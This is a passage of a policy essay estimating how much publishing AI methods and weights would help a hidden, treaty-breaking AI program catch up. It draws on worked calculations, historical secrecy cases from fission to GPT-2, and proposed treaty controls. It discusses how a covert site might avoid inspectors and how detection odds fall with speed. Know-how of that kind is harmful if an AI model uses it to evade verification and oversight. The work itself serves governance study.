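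The program would do better with fewer agents and larger experiments, but how many fewer depends on how well thinking can replace testing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, using the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A value above 1 means extra researchers can largely make up for missing chips, and a value near 0 means they hardly can.

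One version of the calculation gave about 2.6, and another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave about 0. There is too little data for either result to settle the question. A capable open model would let a hidden site advance quickly with a fixed number of chips if the value is near 2.6, but the agents would soon run out of useful things to do if it is near 0.

### The Chinese open developers as a test

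China's open-model developers are a real-world test of how far public knowledge can take a team. They can read every published paper and download each other's models, and if the American accusations are right, some have also copied closed models extensively. They make the leading open models, but they needed a great deal besides what they absorbed.

Much of that was computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s, but developers have since sought much more. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres to get Nvidia chips, and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. The B200, a newer Nvidia chip, has a little more than twice the processing performance of an H100, so the ByteDance project would come to about 80,000 H100e, slightly more than the hidden site has.

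New American restrictions may soon show what happens when such developers lose chips but keep access to published work. Since 19 November 2026, certain overseas data centres have needed a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. GSMinfo gives the threshold as the equivalent of 750 H100s. People familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

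This is only a forecast by unnamed people, and Moonshot might find other chips. But its staff would still have the same papers, software and open models as before, so if they took twice as long, that would be good evidence that free knowledge does not make up for missing hardware. VOA quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs near the level of leading Western developers.

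The companies also had to do original work to make use of what they read. In late 2024, Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters, and showed that it sped up the training of small models. The advantage faded when Moonshot tried Muon on larger models, and the company restored it by stopping the parameters from growing too large and balancing the size of the adjustments. Moonshot reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that its version needed about half the computation of the usual method.

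Even that was not enough for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Some of the numbers inside the network grew out of control during training, and Moonshot had to invent another fix. A team that had only read about Muon would not have had a method that worked at this scale. Moonshot has since published its fixes, so a hidden program could now use them for free. But if open developers stopped publishing, the program would have to find the next such fault itself, and it would need training runs large enough for the fault to appear.

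Despite this effort, the best Chinese open models still trail the best closed ones. Their record suggests that a team can stay close behind a leader by absorbing others' work, but needs its own research even to lead among open models. With a staff of similar quality, the hidden site could probably pass the best open models by some margin, since it has many more chips than DeepSeek used for V3. It would be much less likely to do so if its staff only downloaded models and copied published methods.

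But these companies' record overstates a hidden program's prospects in some respects. The companies publish, recruit and sell openly, and ChinaTalk argues that publishing their weights and architectures has won them trust, worldwide users and brand recognition. A hidden program would have none of these advantages, and it would find it harder to rent chips abroad or send millions of questions to a closed model.

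In other respects it understates their resources. The companies have to earn money, so they use many of their chips to serve customers, while a hidden site could use all of its chips for research. A government could also order its national companies to hand over their private data, practice tasks and unreleased models. If Alibaba's unreleased flagship Qwen model is better than anything the public can download, the Chinese government could pass the best open models without training anything, by demanding a copy.

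## What free knowledge is worth in years: a worked calculation

A hidden program can get better methods for free, while declared developers also get more chips. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how many years the free methods are worth. The result is an illustration, not a forecast, because several inputs are uncertain and one is only an assumption.

Effective compute is the number of chips times the efficiency of the methods run on them, and reading public research changes only the efficiency. As in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the hidden program has 500,000 H100-equivalent chips and declared research has 100 million, a 200-fold gap. I assume that both sides start with equally efficient methods, that the efficiency of public methods then triples each year, which is the rate MIRI uses, and that the hidden program never gets more chips.

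### If declared developers keep growing

In the first case, nobody limits the declared developers. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the declared developers' stock of chips grows at that rate and their methods improve threefold a year, their effective compute grows 9.9-fold a year.

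The gap is easier to picture in years. The program's lag is the time since declared developers had as much effective compute as it has now, assuming they had been growing at the same pace before:

years behind = log(gap) / log(9.9)

| Years from start | Gap if the program absorbs everything | Years behind | Gap if it absorbs nothing | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2.3 | 200 | 2.3 |
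| 1 | 660 | 2.8 | 1,980 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2,200 | 3.4 | 19,600 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 7,200 | 3.9 | 194,000 | 5.3 |

A program that learns nothing from others and has no ideas of its own makes no progress, so it falls another year behind every year. One that absorbs every published method still falls behind by about half a year each year, because it doesn't get the new chips. After three years, published methods will have cut what would otherwise be a 5.3-year lag by about 1.4 years, or roughly a quarter. That share would rise over time but never reach half, since slightly more than half of the declared developers' growth comes from hardware.

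The exact growth rate of chips makes little difference to how much of the lag openness removes. Epoch AI's newer figure is that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the growth of OpenAI's computing power at around fourfold a year. Openness removes 1.6 years of the lag at the lower rate and 1.3 years at the higher one.

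### If declared developers stop

In the second case, a treaty freezes declared AI at its level on the first day, but researchers keep publishing better methods. Declared developers may use these methods to save chips, though not to build anything stronger. The hidden program now has a fixed 200-fold shortfall to make up through better methods alone:

years to catch up = log(200) / log(yearly gain)

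If a hidden program's efficiency triples every year, it rises 81-fold in four years and 243-fold in five, so the program closes the gap in 4.8 years. It could then complete any training run that declared developers could have completed when the treaty began, in the same number of weeks.

If publication stops as well, the program has only its own discoveries. Nobody has measured how fast a secret group of this size would improve its methods, so the rate used here, 1.3-fold a year, is an assumption. At that rate the program needs about 20 years, which is about 15 years longer than if publication continued. Each further year of publication replaces a little over four years of the program's own work.

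Fifteen years is far more than the 1.4 years in the first case, but it is the time needed to reach a fixed level, while the 1.4 years is part of a lag behind a moving frontier. Even in the race, the hidden program would need 4.8 years with publication and 20 without it to reach the level where the declared developers started. Those developers would be far beyond that level by then, so the hidden program would not be the first to have any dangerous capability, though it might be after a halt.

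Comparing the gaps avoids this problem. Three years of published methods make the hidden program 27 times as efficient in both cases. In the race, that reduces a gap of 194,000 to 7,200, which is still far too large to close. After a halt, it reduces a gap of 200 to about 7. Publication therefore matters far more when declared compute is capped than when it grows.

The 15-year estimate depends heavily on the assumption that methods become 1.3 times as efficient each year. A program that improved its methods by only 10 per cent a year would need 56 years by itself, so publication would save it about half a century. One that doubled its efficiency every year would need 7.6 years, and publication would save it less than three. People who think a determined state would rediscover most of what others withheld are in effect assuming that efficiency nearly doubles each year.

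### Partial absorption and late publication

No hidden program would absorb all of the progress. The AI Futures Project's guesses about leakage, from 67 per cent under total research transparency to 14 per cent under its strictest arrangement, can stand in for the share a program would absorb. The share applies to the exponent, so if progress is threefold a year, a program that absorbs half of it improves about 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to threefold over two years.

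| Share absorbed | Race: years behind after three years | Halt: years to catch up by reading alone | Halt: years to catch up by reading and own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 67% | 4.3 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 47% | 4.6 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| 14% | 5.1 | 34 | 12.7 |
| 0% | 5.3 | Never | 20 |

The last column assumes that the program's own discoveries add 1.3-fold a year and never duplicate what it reads. On these figures, filtering what leaves the research sites (47 per cent) would delay the program by a year and a half compared with total transparency, while confining researchers and auditors to the sites (14 per cent) would delay it by more than seven years. The table assumes that public methods improve equally fast under every arrangement, but the AI Futures Project wants regulators to slow them down. Slower public progress has the same effect as poorer absorption, so if public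 methods improve half as fast, a program that uses all of the progress also takes 9.6 years by reading alone.

Publishing everything a year late achieves much less. After a halt, the program would wait a year for the first new paper and then proceed as before, so it would catch up in 5.8 years instead of 4.8. In the race, the same delay would leave it about half a year further behind. A delay sets the program back by a fixed amount of time, whereas the setback from permanently cutting what it can absorb grows with how far it has to go.

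### Faster and slower progress

The threefold rate is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of about two to six. Tadepalli (2026) combined four estimates into a figure of about 2.5 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Half the weight went to the falling cost of running open models, and the rest to three estimates based on training. For a program matching an existing AI, the typical rate of 16 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* may be more relevant.

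| Yearly gain | Basis | Years to close a 200-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | Very small training runs | 18 |
| 2 | Low end of the safety report's range | 7.6 |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli's combined estimate | 5.8 |
| 3 | Baseline | 4.8 |
| 6 | High end of the safety report's range | 3.0 |
| 16 | Catching up with existing models | 1.9 |

If the figure of 16 is right, a halt gives the parties less than two years before a hidden program of this size catches up, unless they also restrict what it can read or download. The post's 80 per cent range implies anything from one year to nearly eight. But the rate comes from years when developers were publishing methods and releasing steadily better open models. It would probably fall if they stopped doing both, though the program could still distil the models it had already downloaded.

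The rate of 1.35 reflects the opposite worry, that published methods do little without large training runs. It matches the twentyfold gain over a decade that Gundlach and colleagues suggest for runs of 10^16 operations. That rate is too pessimistic for this program, because one H100 can do a run of that size in about half a minute, while 500,000 could do a run of 10^27 operations in about eleven weeks.

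A better reason to doubt that a site with a fixed number of chips could improve threefold a year is that the historical rate may depend on growing training runs. The training runs of notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period in which the rate was measured, and Gundlach and colleagues think this growth may explain most of the measured progress in methods. They give the example of a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. The series appears to become about 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with the old LSTM design, but shows no yearly progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because every model in it is twice as efficient as that transformer. A hidden site already has transformers and can't keep enlarging its runs, so it would get none of that 63 per cent.

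The extreme version of this view counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale. Tadepalli puts these at 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, or about 9 per cent a year, based on an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. At that rate, a 200-fold gap would take almost 60 years to close. The true rate for a large hidden site is probably well above 9 per cent, since many methods that depend on scale would still work there.

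### More chips or fewer

The starting gap matters less while publication continues. Each tripling of the hidden program's chips saves it one year at the threefold rate, but more than four years if it has to rely on its own work. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* cited the project's median estimate that a secret program could acquire 1.5 million H100e. The project replied that this figure does not yet account for detection.

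| Hidden chips (H100e) | Gap | Years to catch up with publication | Years from own work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 1,333 | 6.5 | 27 |
| 500,000 | 200 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 1,500,000 | 67 | 3.8 | 16 |

Losing chips also slows an isolated program more. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed every year and could not be replaced, the program with 500,000 H100e would still catch up in 5.3 years if publication continued. Working alone, it would need 34 years instead of 20. Failures of 23 per cent a year would cancel out its own discoveries.

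The 200-fold gap may also be the wrong one to close, because it compares the hidden site with all declared research, which is spread across many companies and includes a great many experiments. Suppose the best declared model came from a three-month run on 5 million chips. The hidden program has a tenth as many, so it could repeat that run in the same time once its methods were ten times as efficient. Reaching that efficiency would take 2.1 years with publication and about nine without it. The program could also start at once with the original methods and finish the run in two and a half years. The 200-fold gap is a better guide to how quickly the program could do everything that led up to the run, such as testing ideas and preparing data, but it would have much less of that work to do if it could get the finished recipe.

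### What the calculation leaves out

The equation treats chips and methods as perfect substitutes, which is inaccurate at small scales. It implies that a group with 50 H100s would match 100 million in about 13 years at the threefold rate. But a large model needs a certain amount of memory to run and several times more to train. Below some minimum number of chips, a better method doesn't help unless it also makes the model smaller. A site with 500,000 H100e is far above that minimum for today's models, so leaving out memory matters mainly for small groups.

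The calculation also assumes that the program can get suitable data, although companies keep much of the best data private. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better text accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. If future gains split the same way and the program could get none of the new data, its yearly gain would drop from threefold to 1.4-fold. The program would then need about fourteen and a half years to close the gap by reading papers.

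A slower program is also more likely to be caught before it finishes. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of finding the site each year, the program would have a 60 per cent chance of staying hidden for the 4.8 years it needs with publication, but only a 12 per cent chance of staying hidden for 20 years. The 10 per cent is invented, and the real chance would vary as inspectors gained experience and the program changed its methods of hiding. But any steady risk of discovery adds to the value of slowing the program down.

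Automated research, by contrast, could speed up the hidden program's own progress over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that better methods come largely from ordinary AI research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early. If the program began by improving 1.3-fold a year and automation doubled the pace every five years, it would be improving 1.7-fold a year after five years. It would close the gap in just under ten years, half the time it would need at a constant rate.

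Tadepalli examined whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is roughly the position of a hidden site. In his mathematical model, AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, and each chip has to do more work on the tasks that AI can already do. If AI learns new tasks too slowly, the work that only people can do holds everything up. If efficiency improves too slowly, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli tests the second condition with a ratio:

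returns to efficiency = yearly growth in efficiency / yearly growth in research effort

Dividing the logarithmic growth rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives a ratio of 1.07. Progress can accelerate indefinitely if this ratio is above 1 and AI also learns new tasks fast enough. The ratio's 95 per cent range is 0.45 to 2.52, so it could be above or below 1. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

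His model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed to train new models and test ideas. A hidden site would have to divide its chips among all three uses, so it would probably find acceleration harder than the simulations imply. If it did accelerate, stopping publication would delay it by far less than the 15 years in the simple calculation, because the program would soon produce for itself much of the research it could no longer read.

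## What earlier attempts to withhold science achieved

Withholding research delays a hidden program only if the people who could publish it keep quiet. Scientists, companies and governments have tried to withhold work on atomic fission, uranium centrifuges, cryptography, influenza viruses and an early language model. Four conditions seem to explain much of how these attempts turned out. Withholding works better if few people can produce the knowledge, if they agree to keep quiet before the important parts are public, if using the knowledge still requires something physical that is hard to get, and if nobody outside the agreement could gain by publishing or selling the same thing.

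### Nuclear fission, 1939–42

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei can split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it would start a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls writing to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February 1939 to suggest that physicists in England, France and America discuss the results privately.

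Only two groups were then measuring these neutrons, Joliot's in Paris and one at Columbia University that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, they came close to an agreement. Szilard had promised to cable Joliot if the Americans decided anything. No cable came for weeks, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same but asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers.

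On 31 March, Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, which would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

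Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues seriously doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees. The French also risked losing the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. An American press release had wrongly suggested that a Washington laboratory had beaten them to their discovery. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

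On 22 April, Joliot's group published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing research on fission, but American journals kept publishing it. In the spring of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a voluntary review committee. Journal editors would send it papers on fission, and it would pass the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without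 government help. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

The most valuable American secret may have been a measurement of graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940, Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to agree. German physicists then made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of whether American law would allow the government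 to classify AI research, quotes a similar account.

Some historians dispute this. In 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed that impurities could explain the bad result, and the army apparently decided that very pure graphite would cost too much when Norway could supply heavy water. If so, the Germans would have learned little from the American figure that Hanle had not already shown, although officials might have taken it more seriously. Withholding the figure also misled the British, who followed French refugees in preferring heavy water and thought carbon an unlikely choice.

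Withholding another paper probably gained very little time. In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later called plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had much the same idea in Germany by July.

The halt in publication was itself a clue to the secret work. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading Western nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to tell him. Soviet spies had already supplied more direct evidence, so Flerov's letter probably mattered less than it might seem. But the staff of a hidden AI program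 could make the same inference if papers on one kind of training method suddenly stopped.

### Gas centrifuges from 1960

The closest precedent for a treaty is an understanding among four governments about the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium. The American bomb program gave up on centrifuges in 1944 because they kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, and his colleagues later solved the problem, partly by balancing the spinning part on the tip of a needle and using loose bearings that let it settle around its own centre of mass.

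Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, calls these ideas clever but hardly revolutionary. Much of the engineering was decades old, but the Americans had left all their centrifuge work to one laboratory, and its failure convinced them that the method was not worth pursuing. As with German graphite, one group's mistake misdirected a national program.

The Soviets released Zippe in 1956 without letting him take any notes with him. "I had it in my head," he says in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. He rebuilt the centrifuge at the University of Virginia, and his 1958 and 1959 reports, which included diagrams and photographs, were unclassified.

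In February 1960, the company that managed America's Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory estimated how quickly other countries could use centrifuges to make uranium for bombs. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) lists the estimates as about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for Israel or Brazil, and eight for Egypt or Cuba with outside help. A small plant would need only about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for the older method, gaseous diffusion.

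American secrecy would have achieved little by itself. According to an official document published by the National Security Archive, German and Dutch centrifuge work equalled or surpassed America's. In July 1960, American officials visited West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, and by early 1961 all four governments had agreed to classify the technology, though they never wrote the agreement down. Each depended on the others, since German law did not allow the government to classify work that the British or Dutch left open.

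The Americans proposed to classify new and improved centrifuges and the design of whole plants, but they could not withdraw what Zippe and the Germans had already published. News of the talks also leaked. In October, American newspapers ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make atomic bombs, from which every government could learn that the method was worth pursuing.

The four governments kept centrifuge technology to a small group of people. By the end of 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had held clearances for it, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. But China had already received the technology from the Soviet Union, which was not part of the agreement. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, copied the designs of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. An article in Physics Today (2008) describes how Pakistan used them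 to make the fuel for its first bomb and how Khan later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Burr notes that, besides blueprints, Khan's organisation needed secret purchasing networks to get equipment.

Other countries did not need stolen designs. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic machine without foreign help. According to Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, thirteen of the twenty had built enrichment facilities without foreign help. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as once-advanced manufacturing tools became ordinary.

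Secrecy probably still caused some delay. According to 1960 estimates, even the slowest countries could have had bomb material by 1968, but Pakistan produced it only in the 1980s, with stolen designs. This gap overstates secrecy's effect, because most countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. Jenkins notes that Kemp himself does not want to abolish controls, which force a country to spend time fixing its own mistakes and can keep high-performance centrifuges out of its reach.

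### Cryptography around 1980

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, worked out a practical version in 1973 and kept it secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found and published the same method in 1977. Complete secrecy inside one disciplined agency had kept the method from the public for about four years.

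GCHQ's American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), tried to control what academics did next. An NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' institute that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1980 the agency's director, Bobby Inman, objected to two research proposals before the National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research. The proposals came from Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, two of the three MIT inventors. Inman's letters, described in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), warned that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security and suggested that both men contact the NSA for support.

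In 1981, a group of academics and officials agreed that researchers would voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Only some researchers took part.

The system faded because it covered too little. The main ideas were already in print, and anyone with a computer could use a published method. Foreign researchers had no reason to take part, and banks and computer companies increasingly wanted good codes. In 1989, Xerox withheld a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers, after the NSA objected, but somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

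Compulsory controls did little better. American export law required a licence for encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own without one. Mark and Scher report that a district court agreed in 1996 that the requirement restricted his freedom of speech, but the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so the law is still unsettled.

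### The bird-flu papers, 2011–12

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, a board advising the American government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the mutations and detailed methods out of the teams' papers. The board could not compel the journals, which were willing to consider the request but wanted the government to find a way to give the details to scientists who needed them.

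Nobody found a workable way to share the full details of the two H5N1 papers with only selected readers. Health officials in countries with H5N1 wanted to watch for the mutations, and vaccine researchers wanted to test their products against them. Somebody would have had to choose readers in many countries and stop them from passing the details on. American export rules generally exempt research meant for open publication, so details withheld from publication might have needed licences before foreign scientists could see them. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

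The advisory board reversed its position in March, after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government still demanded an export licence for Fouchier's paper. Both papers were out by late June, so withholding had delayed publication by about six months. That figure overstates its effect, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011.

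The researchers had more success pausing the experiments. In January 2012, 39 leading flu scientists promised to suspend this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. It needed the consent of only a few dozen people who knew each other, whereas limiting who could read the papers required agreement among governments, journals and health agencies around the world.

### GPT-2, 2019

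OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released increasingly large versions until November, when it published the largest. The two Brown University students who copied it published their model in August, after using about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced his own copy in June but decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI, which made little difference because the Brown students could publish theirs anyway.

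OpenAI had not agreed this policy with anyone else, and it had described its method. Others trying to reproduce the work therefore only had to spend the time and money needed to repeat the training.

### Comparing the conditions

The judgements in this table are rough, and the fission row appears twice because so much changed in a year:

| Case | Few producers | Early | Physical bottleneck | No attractive outsider | Outcome |
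|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Yes | Nearly | Yes | No | Collapsed within about two months |
| Fission, from 1940 | Yes | For some results | Yes | Mostly | Held during the war, apart from spies |
| Centrifuges | Yes, at first | No | Weakened over time | No | Probably slowed the spread |
| Cryptography | No | No | No | No | Faded |
| Bird flu | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly | About six months' delay |
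| GPT-2 | Yes, briefly | No | Weak | No | Six months until a public copy |

In 1939, only a few groups were producing the research, but withholding it failed because one of the two leading groups refused to withhold its results. The bird-flu research also came from only a few groups, and hardly any outsiders were trying to publish first, but too many people had a good claim to read the results for withholding to work.

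AI only partly meets the condition that there be few producers. Perhaps a dozen companies release most of the strongest open-weight models, few enough for governments to deal with individually, but methods come from many more places. Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations he studied, so a university group could publish the next one. Fermi and Joliot had far fewer competitors in 1939.

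It is too late to withhold the methods behind today's models, since the transformer, the main training recipes and many capable models are public. Governments were in a similar position with centrifuges in 1960, when they could protect only later improvements. It might not be too late to withhold methods that superintelligence needs and that nobody has discovered, or that one company has kept secret. But the Berkeley physicists who published the first step towards plutonium in June 1940 had not noticed its connection with fission, and AI researchers could likewise publish a paper without recognising its danger.

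AI best meets the condition of having a bottleneck, because it depends on chips, but the centrifuge shows how such a bottleneck can weaken. According to Physics Today, gaseous-diffusion plants use about 10,000 watts per square metre, while a centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly as much as a restaurant kitchen or similar business. By 1961 an Oak Ridge chemist thought the chances of locating a deliberately hidden centrifuge plant were very poor. MIRI fears that much more efficient training methods would make hidden AI clusters similarly hard to find.

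Outsiders are currently the biggest obstacle to withholding AI. If American companies withhold their models, Chinese companies can win users and prestige by releasing theirs, and vice versa. A treaty binding both countries would stop the largest competitors from releasing models, but a developer in France or the Gulf would then attract more attention for anything it released. That developer might also hire researchers from American or Chinese companies, who could rebuild from memory what they had left behind, as Zippe did.

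## How treaty parties could withhold research together, and what it would cost them

A hidden program would obtain published papers, downloadable models and companies' private training methods in different ways, so treaty parties would need a rule for each. They could review papers before publication, limit the release of weights, and improve security for what companies already keep private. They would also have to decide whether to share withheld work with each other and whether to publish it later.

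Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on frontier AI research, and several would help here. Three are meant to stop dangerous AIs, methods and data from being developed or spreading. These make cheating harder but don't show inspectors whether anyone is cheating, so, as he notes, they are not verification in the usual sense.

### Reviewing papers before publication

In Scher's version, organisations and researchers whose legal work is close to forbidden work would send their results to inspectors before publishing. Software could screen the submissions, and the inspectors would check that nobody had broken the ban. An agreement to withhold research would also need a check on whether legal work would help somebody else break the ban. For example, a way to train medical models with a third of the chips might be legal to develop but very useful at a hidden site.

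The reviewers could clear a paper, ask for cuts, hold it for a fixed period or withhold it indefinitely. Scher also suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, mainly so that nobody does forbidden research by accident. Registration would also let reviewers warn a team before it discussed a sensitive idea with dozens of colleagues.

Computer scientists often write code in public repositories, so anyone may be able to see a method long before its paper is ready. Scher says this practice would have to change for high-risk work.

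The screening software would make mistakes. Suppose researchers submit 10,000 papers a month, of which 50 are sensitive, and the software catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 2 per cent of the rest. Human reviewers would then receive 244 papers, and their review would delay the 199 harmless ones. The other 5 sensitive papers would be published without review, and nobody could recall them.

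### Limiting the release of weights

To withhold weights, the parties would have to agree on a threshold above which nobody may release a model. They could define it by training computation, number of parameters or test results. China's draft export rules use all three measures, each of which has a weakness. ChinaTalk points out that developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could keep it just under a limit.

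A limit on computation loosens as methods improve, so the parties would have to keep lowering it. At the threefold yearly rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations three years from now would be as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^26 today.

Test results are closest to what the parties care about, but Scher says nobody can yet put a reliable upper bound on an AI's abilities. People who download a model can train it further and may find abilities the testers missed, and by then it is too late to withdraw the model.

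Scher suggests that developers might have to limit computer code to less than 5 per cent of a model's training text, and hold its scores on AI-research tests below a set level, to keep hidden programs from getting AIs that can do AI research. The parties could release a model limited in this way with less worry, but it would be much less useful to programmers.

Customers could still use the restricted models through the developer's own servers. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Chinese draft, the rules would cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of it through an app or an API. A foreign hospital could therefore send questions to the model, but would lose access if the developer or its government cut it off.

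The closest precedent Scher gives for several countries jointly controlling a type of software is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among dozens of countries. In 2013, its members added "intrusion software", which people can use to break into computers, to their control list.

### Protecting private methods and sharing withheld ones

Scher expects that if the leading developers neither publish nor leak their methods, outsiders will learn only what open developers know, which may be several months behind the frontier. He would also protect valuable data, such as good training environments. To stop researchers in sensitive jobs from doing forbidden research unnoticed, he suggests they work in secure buildings without their own phones or computers. Such buildings would also make leaks harder.

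Scher says that withholding research would delay a secret project at first but would not give continuing assurance. States may already have stolen some methods, although these would become outdated. A hidden program would also keep working during the delay. After five years of good security, the parties would know that little of their research had reached it, but not how much it had discovered on its own.

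Some withheld research would help safety researchers and inspectors, so the parties might put it in a shared library. Cleared readers could study the papers in a guarded room, and the library could record who read what. The American committee that withheld fission papers in 1940 passed them to selected physicists in a similar way, but those physicists were all working for the same side.

A treaty library would serve governments that do not trust each other and are the most likely to have chips to hide. Any of them could send a reader to memorise the best ideas and pass them to a hidden program, and the visit would look ordinary in the library's records. In the earlier calculation for a halt, a program with 500,000 H100e caught up in 3.9 years if it could use every new method and add its own discoveries, compared with 20 years on its own. If the library held everything, a member's hidden program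 would still need only 3.9 years, so the treaty would keep the research only from non-members.

The parties could reduce this danger by keeping the most sensitive methods out of the library. Its staff could also answer questions without showing the papers. A safety researcher might ask whether a certain training method makes models harder to supervise, and get an answer without learning how the method works. But each staff member would come from some country, and that country's government might question them.

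Delayed publication avoids the problem of choosing readers. A journal could hold a paper for a year and then print it with its original date, so the authors would keep the credit. This would set a hidden program back by only about a year, so it is most useful when the parties can use the delay to prepare. If a new method halved the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run, for example, inspectors could lower their limit on unmonitored clusters before everyone learned the method.

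### What the rules would not reach

None of these rules affects copies that people have already downloaded, and other researchers could rediscover a withheld method. If three university groups are working on the same problem, withholding the first group's paper achieves little unless the other two also withhold their results, and the reviewers would have to tell those two groups why.

Countries outside the agreement could keep publishing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped advanced development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are about building AI, but a developer that caught up could also publish its methods and weights.

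### Why each party would want to publish

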